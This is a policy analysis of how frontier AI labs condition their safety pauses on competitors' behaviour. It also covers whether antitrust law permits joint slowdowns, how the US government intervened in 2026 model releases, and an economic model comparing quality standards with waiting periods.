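Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, was much stricter on paper. PC Gamer quotes it as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their capabilities outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

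The promise was somewhat less absolute than later accounts suggest. In a footnote added in October 2024, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The footnote came six months before OpenAI published its clause and was broader in one respect, since a rival only had to be close to the threshold.

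On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the general commitment to pause. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026) attributes this reasoning to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

Anthropic gives much the same reason in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one lab paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of what rivals might do later.

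The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes keeping or improving its current safeguards against its models helping people make chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It does not promise to follow its recommendations for the industry if other companies don't.

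An appendix adds three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model, when Anthropic has or will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
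| Strong evidence that all those with a highly capable model, or close to one, can show that the risk is contained | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
| Strong evidence that one has a clearly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic therefore promises to delay when it is well ahead, or when all its close rivals are careful. In both cases it loses relatively little by waiting. It makes no promise to delay when several labs are closely matched and one of them is careless or secretive, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. A single silent competitor removes the obligation. If four rivals each had an independent 80 percent chance of providing convincing evidence, all four would do so only 41 percent of the time.

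Anthropic can still choose to pause in any of these situations. Anthropic (2026) made this explicit in version 3.1 on April 2, five days before announcing that it was withholding Mythos Preview.

The policy also covers decisions that Anthropic justifies by pointing to the danger from other labs' models. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on this argument, its risk report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors.

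OpenAI's clause requires the company to remain stricter than the rival it cites, a safeguard that Anthropic's rule lacks. But Anthropic's rule covers more decisions. OpenAI's advisory group can informally take rivals' releases into account without telling anyone, and Anthropic's rule would cover that.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have stopped trusting any lab's safety promises. He asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

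### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation a year before Anthropic's revision. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework says that some precautions do much less good unless the whole field adopts them, and that Google's own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This is less specific than OpenAI's clause because it names no triggering event and doesn't require Google to announce a change of position or to remain more careful than the least careful lab.

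Meta's framework from the same month reserved its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a harm that people could already cause with existing tools did not count. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired its own criteria, one of which is that a harm must be "net new". Unlike Meta, OpenAI gives an example date for its baseline, 2021. If a lab instead compares its model with whatever is available at the time, each dangerous release makes the next one look more acceptable.

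### How two labs can lower each other's safeguards

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The fear is that two labs will each cite the other as a reason to loosen safeguards until neither has much protection left. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its rival would prevent this if labs could measure each other's safeguards exactly, but they can't.

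Suppose labs A and B each block 95 percent of dangerous requests, and both have adopted OpenAI's rule. With perfect information, neither can lower its safeguards by citing the other, because it would have to stay above 95 percent. But suppose each underestimates its rival by 10 percentage points. Its staff read about successful misuse of the rival's model and can find ways around the filters themselves, but they don't see the accounts that the rival has banned. Each lab then aims for one point more than its estimate of the rival:

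| Lab making the change | What its rival really blocks | What it thinks its rival blocks | Its own new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 85% | 86% |
| B | 86% | 76% | 77% |
| A | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| B | 68% | 58% | 59% |

After four changes, lab A lets through 32 percent of dangerous requests and lab B 41 percent, up from 5 percent each. Both labs believe they have followed the rule each time. A requirement that each change leave the overall risk about the same may not stop the safeguards from weakening either, because each lab compares its next small change with a world that the previous change has already made more dangerous.

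The decline continues as long as the error exceeds the margin by which each lab tries to beat its rival. A required margin of 10 points would stop it in this example, but OpenAI's rule doesn't specify one. Better measurement would also help. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests several labs' models for dangerous capabilities, and if it published comparable results for their safeguards, it would be harder for a lab to rely on a convenient guess.

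No lab is known to have set off such a decline. In 2026 the leading labs added restrictions to their strongest models, and rivals copied some of those restrictions. Anthropic's promises to match better safeguards could help raise standards in the same way, though they too depend on good information about competitors.

### Would a stricter rule survive?

Kaplan's argument matters in practice because a company will drop a rule if keeping it would ruin the company, and everyone who relied on the rule will be unprepared. If a lab adopts a more modest rule and is open about how competition will affect it, the rule may provide more protection because the lab might actually keep it.

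Anthropic's history gives this some support. The company abandoned its pledge before rivals had made it too hard to keep. It had also loosened a smaller rule in May 2025, so that its model weights no longer had to be secure against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that security standard. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not warrant protection against such people. Competition may have had nothing to do with this change, but the change shows how easily a lab can loosen its own rule shortly before having to meet it.

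OpenAI's August slowdown is evidence on the other side. The company slowed work on Astra under a rule that applied regardless of what its competitors did, and Astra sold well when it came out. A leading lab can evidently keep a strict rule for a few weeks without serious commercial harm. Whether it could do so for a year is much less certain, and Anthropic's argument is mainly about long pauses.

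A conditional rule can also give rivals more reason to wait than a promise to wait whatever happens. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, both keep to a safe pace because each knows that if it sped up, the other would too. But a conditional rule has this effect only if rivals can tell whether the condition has been met, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know.

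Both companies now say they would prefer common rules. Anthropic thinks the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have outside bodies decide whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. At each new level of capability, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how a lab would pass, and those details would determine whether the rule ever delayed anyone.

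### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must tell buyers about the main risks. Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section is about 69,800 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Shareholders can sue over risks they weren't told about, so companies have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong. The length of such a list is therefore weak evidence of what the company intends to do.

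The prospectus was more cautious about delay than Amodei's essays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from it that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also thinks the company plays down there its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He describes the core of the business plan as using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

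Five weeks later, and 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next pretraining run by six weeks without waiting for anyone else. Investors who read the prospectus as Mowshowitz did would not have expected this. But six weeks is a short delay, and companies tend to include in a prospectus only what they can safely promise, which may be less than they are willing to do.

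Anthropic's legal form gives it some freedom to make such choices. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Directors of an ordinary company can also postpone a product, but they usually have to justify the delay as good for shareholders in the long run. Anthropic's directors can choose a delay that they expect to cost shareholders money, provided they have weighed both interests. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over how directors balance the two, and courts give wide latitude to directors who are well informed and have no personal interest in the decision.

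The law permits a delay but does not require one. The same directors could decide that a quick release serves humanity better, perhaps because it keeps a careful lab at the front. Anthropic's founders will probably keep control of that choice. Mowshowitz writes that a special class of share lets them largely run the company indefinitely, and that together with employees they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Outside shareholders who wanted faster releases could sell their shares but would struggle to force a change. The trust might have just as much trouble imposing a delay that the founders opposed.

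## Competition law and government control of release dates

The directors of Anthropic and OpenAI can each postpone their own company's models on their own authority. If the two companies agreed to postpone their models, they might break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. A government can remove this problem by setting the rules itself. In 2026 the US government began to influence release dates directly, before Congress had passed any law about them.

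### Why an agreement is different

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It doesn't apply to a lab that decides alone to wait, even if the lab hopes others will copy it. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output are the standard example, and a joint pause is in form a promise by competitors not to develop or sell certain products.

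Safety might not count as a justification even under the rule of reason. In the Professional Engineers case of 1978, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a lab's lawyers must advise it before any court has decided this. Defendants who lose pay three times the damages, and customers and state governments can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement.

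The legal risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to stop. A contract between the labs carries the most risk. As a compromise, each lab could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, though one lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market. A plaintiff would also use the notices, checks and penalties that would make rivals trust a pause as evidence of an agreement.

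Labs might avoid some antitrust risk by slowing down without a contract. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm keeps to a safe pace because it can see that the other is doing so. US law generally allows rivals to react to each other's visible conduct. Published reports from outside evaluators would help labs see each other's pace, with less legal risk than private talks about launch plans.

Public offers to slow down if rivals do the same are legally riskier. Anthropic has written that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition agencies, took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for describing on a call with investors the terms on which it would end a price war with its only rival. An offer about safety is easier to defend than one about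 prices, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer a lab to announce what it will do regardless of its rivals. The drawback is that such an announcement gives rivals less reason to wait than a conditional promise does.

### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit production or technical development. It covers agreements between American companies if they affect competition in the EU. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

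In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The agreement limited technical development but did not fix prices. An agreement among AI labs to hold back a model would also limit technical development, although the model might endanger the public, whereas the carmakers' technology would have benefited it.

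EU law has a clearer exception than US law. Companies can defend an agreement by proving that it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing and importing the least efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of buying more efficient machines.

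Labs could argue that a joint delay is necessary because a lab that waits alone achieves little, but they would find it harder to prove the benefit. Nobody can calculate how much a two-month delay reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe as confidently as the Commission could calculate how much electricity a washing machine saves. The agreement would also have to be narrow. A pause on models that fail a particular test would be easier to defend than a general promise to release less often.

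### A lawsuit and a request for a waiver

In his first pacing essay, Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". He wanted the government to mediate between labs, or at least issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting work.

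Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They claim the companies agreed to slow down, reducing the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that most of the coordination took place on September 12, when the other companies' leaders publicly supported Amodei's proposals. The plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down alone, or to labs asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

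Public support for an essay that contains no agreed terms is weak evidence of a conspiracy. Four days after the plaintiffs filed the suit, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other, which does not look like a joint slowdown. But even a weak case costs money to defend, and it could make labs more reluctant to discuss an actual joint slowdown.

The waiver had little support in Washington. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) describes the companies' request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.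 That is much broader than the waiver Amodei described, which would cover only conversations.

Most specialists also oppose an exemption, but many would like clearer guidance, which was the most common view among the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would not stop a private lawsuit like the one filed in September. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Another objected to letting agencies balance competition against safety, arguing that this is beyond their expertise and could lead them to weigh many other social and economic goals against competition.

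In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into how they should treat collaboration between competitors. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told them to ask whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation. A joint AI slowdown would restrict output and innovation by design, but sharing test methods or warnings about dangerous behaviour need not restrict either. This helps explain why Miller thinks, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests. An article in Lawfare proposes guidance that would put good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

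Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution. If the law required every developer to stop at a specified capability level, labs that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other.

### How the US government came to affect launches

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in late June 2026. At the government's request, the company first gave the model only to about 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and said it did not want government-controlled access to become normal.

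Two weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers, days after their June 9 launch. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned a few days later. Anthropic had chosen when to launch Fable 5, its best public model, but the government then kept it unavailable for more than two weeks.

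The United States has no general law requiring approval before a model goes on sale, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* gives no legal basis for either step. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but refusing would have been risky because the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market.

OpenAI said it was working with the White House on a repeatable process for later releases. By August the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release. Siegler notes that other AI leaders had endorsed Hassabis's proposal for a standards body to test these models. Google took part in voluntary government checks before opening Gemini 4 Argon to everyone in October.

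On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". It includes commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and isn't legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of these commitments requires a lab to postpone a model.

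If labs agreed to slow down, signing the agreement at the White House would not protect them from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal approval by officials does not excuse an agreement that breaks the Sherman Act.

Government review also makes release order harder to plan. Rivals often launch within a week of each other, so a review that takes two weeks for one lab and three for another can reverse their order. A lab that doesn't know when it will get permission can't hold a model ready to launch minutes after a rival's. Labs may also have a reason to cultivate good relations with the reviewers.

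### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, no American law in force sets a minimum testing period or requires a licence to release a model. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the main federal proposals, none of which has become law.

| Rule | Status | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No required delay; developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days |
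| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | No required delay; similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No required delay |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

California's law can still affect a release indirectly, because a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. If the framework requires certain safeguards before launch, the state can seek a fine from a lab that launches without them. The lab can change the framework, but it has to publish the change and the reasons for it.

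The two federal proposals would affect different stages. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would cover only public release, so a lab might still use an unapproved model to build its successor. The SAFE AI Act would slow development itself by limiting capability growth. It would also place government evaluators inside the companies, who could check whether labs were keeping to the limits. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start.

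Qi treats the EU's AI Act as a minimum standard that a model must meet before it can go on the market. This is true of some high-risk uses, such as medical devices. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, but they don't need a licence before release. Qi also points out that the bodies writing the EU's technical standards have repeatedly missed their deadlines. A lab that can't find out what a standard requires may face a delay of unknown length.

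Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before public launch. By October 2025, officials had approved thousands of filings.

### A minimum standard or a waiting period?

Qi uses the release race to compare two kinds of rule. Under a minimum standard, a lab may release its model once the model is good enough. Under a waiting period, a lab must wait a fixed time between announcing that its model is finished and releasing it. Qi concludes that the right standard produces the best possible result and that any waiting period makes things worse.

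In the example used earlier, the first lab gets 60 percent of the market (α = 0.6) and releases at month 3.6, when its model's quality is 0.51. Qi measures harm as the square of the model's shortfall from perfect quality, so this model's harm is 0.49², or 0.24. If society cares as much about a unit of harm as about a unit of value to users, the best release date is month 13.2, when quality is 0.93 and harm is 0.005. A law that forbids releasing a model with quality below 0.93 makes both labs wait until that month, because neither can gain by hurrying. Each lab then earns 0.357, about 25 percent more than in the race.

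If the law instead requires a two-month wait during which the lab may not change its model, Qi argues that labs will announce two months earlier, at month 1.6, to protect their place in the race. They would still release at month 3.6, but the models would have a quality of only 0.27, and harm would more than double to 0.53.

This does not follow from Qi's own equations. A lab that announced at month 1.6 and released at month 3.6 would earn

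0.6 × *e*^(−0.02×3.6) × 0.27 = 0.15

If a lab let its rival go first, then announced at month 12 and released at month 14, it would earn 0.27. No lab would want to lead on those terms. The two-month wait between announcement and release delays every lab's revenue equally, so it reduces the payoffs from leading and following by the same 4 percent and does not change the choice between them. The first lab therefore still announces at month 3.6. It releases at month 5.6, with the same quality as before.

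If the lab is allowed to keep improving its model during the wait, it can announce at month 1.6 and release at month 3.6, as if the rule didn't exist. Qi's figure of 0.27 combines the announcement date from this case with the quality of a frozen model.

| Rule | First announcement | First release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 3.6 | Month 3.6 | 0.51 |
| Two-month wait, according to Qi | Month 1.6 | Month 3.6 | 0.27 |
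| Two-month wait, model frozen | Month 3.6 | Month 5.6 | 0.51 |
| Two-month wait, development continues | Month 1.6 | Month 3.6 | 0.51 |
| Minimum standard of 0.93 | Month 13.2 | Month 13.2 | 0.93 |

A short waiting period is therefore much less harmful than Qi claims, but it doesn't improve the model. A longer one can, if development continues during the wait. With a six-month wait, for example, no lab can release before month 6, when quality is 0.70.

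Qi's argument against waiting periods assumes that development stops at the announcement, as Qi acknowledges. This is partly realistic, since reviewers want to test the version that customers will get. But a lab can still improve the filters around a model without retraining it, and reviewers may find faults that the lab missed. The lab can also train its next model in the meantime. If it releases six models a year and each waits two months, customers still get six models a year, but each is two months older. The deployment lag also grows by two months, which makes it easier to race in secret.

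The case for a quality standard also depends on more developed models being safer, which doesn't hold for hacking. Further training made Astra more dangerous, so OpenAI had to add safeguards. Suppose harm equals a model's capability multiplied by the share of dangerous requests that get past its safeguards, and that this share is 10 percent. Raising capability from 0.51 to 0.93 then raises harm from 0.051 to 0.093. To keep harm from rising, the lab would have to cut the share to 5.5 percent. A standard for such dangers should therefore test the safeguards rather than the model's general quality. A waiting period in which the lab may improve only the safeguards could then be useful.

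Qi also considers a tax equal to the harm a model does. With α = 0.7, the tax moves the first release from month 1.9 to month 3.9 and closes 54 percent of the gap in social welfare between an unregulated race and the best outcome. The labs still hurry because the tax does not remove the reward for being first. Legal liability, which the draft SAFE AI Act would impose for some unintended actions by AI models, could have a similar effect if courts could measure the harm and companies could pay for it.

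### Do these rules protect the leading labs?

Many critics think the labs want rules that will keep competitors out. The Trump administration called their request for an exemption "moat-digging", and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

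Qi's model partly supports the critics. If both labs could bind themselves to wait until month 12, the date a monopolist would choose, each would earn 25 percent more than in the race. Customers would get better models but have nothing to buy for the first year, so a competition agency would have good reason to be suspicious even if the labs sincerely wanted to make their models safer.

Qi also argues that a market with fewer AI companies is safer because those companies release later. This argument would be convenient for companies already in the market, but it depends on the doubtful assumption, discussed earlier, that the first lab keeps the same market share no matter how many rivals it has.

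The main reply is that a government can set a standard without letting the labs choose it or exempting them from competition law. The labs may still profit from such a rule, but they can't use it to justify fixing prices or dividing up customers. Even if they do profit, that doesn't show that the danger is invented.

Whether a rule protects the leader depends on which labs it covers. Suppose the leading lab's capability is 100, a challenger's is 90, and each gains 10 points a quarter. If the rule limits both labs to 5 points a quarter, the challenger stays 10 points behind and needs six months instead of three to reach 100. If the limit applies only above 100, the challenger still reaches 100 in three months, but the leader has only reached 105 by then, so the gap has halved to 5 points.

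Fixed costs can still favour large companies, since a $5 million test is a minor expense for OpenAI but a serious one for a start-up. New York's law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares small companies the expense but would also exempt one that built a dangerous model.
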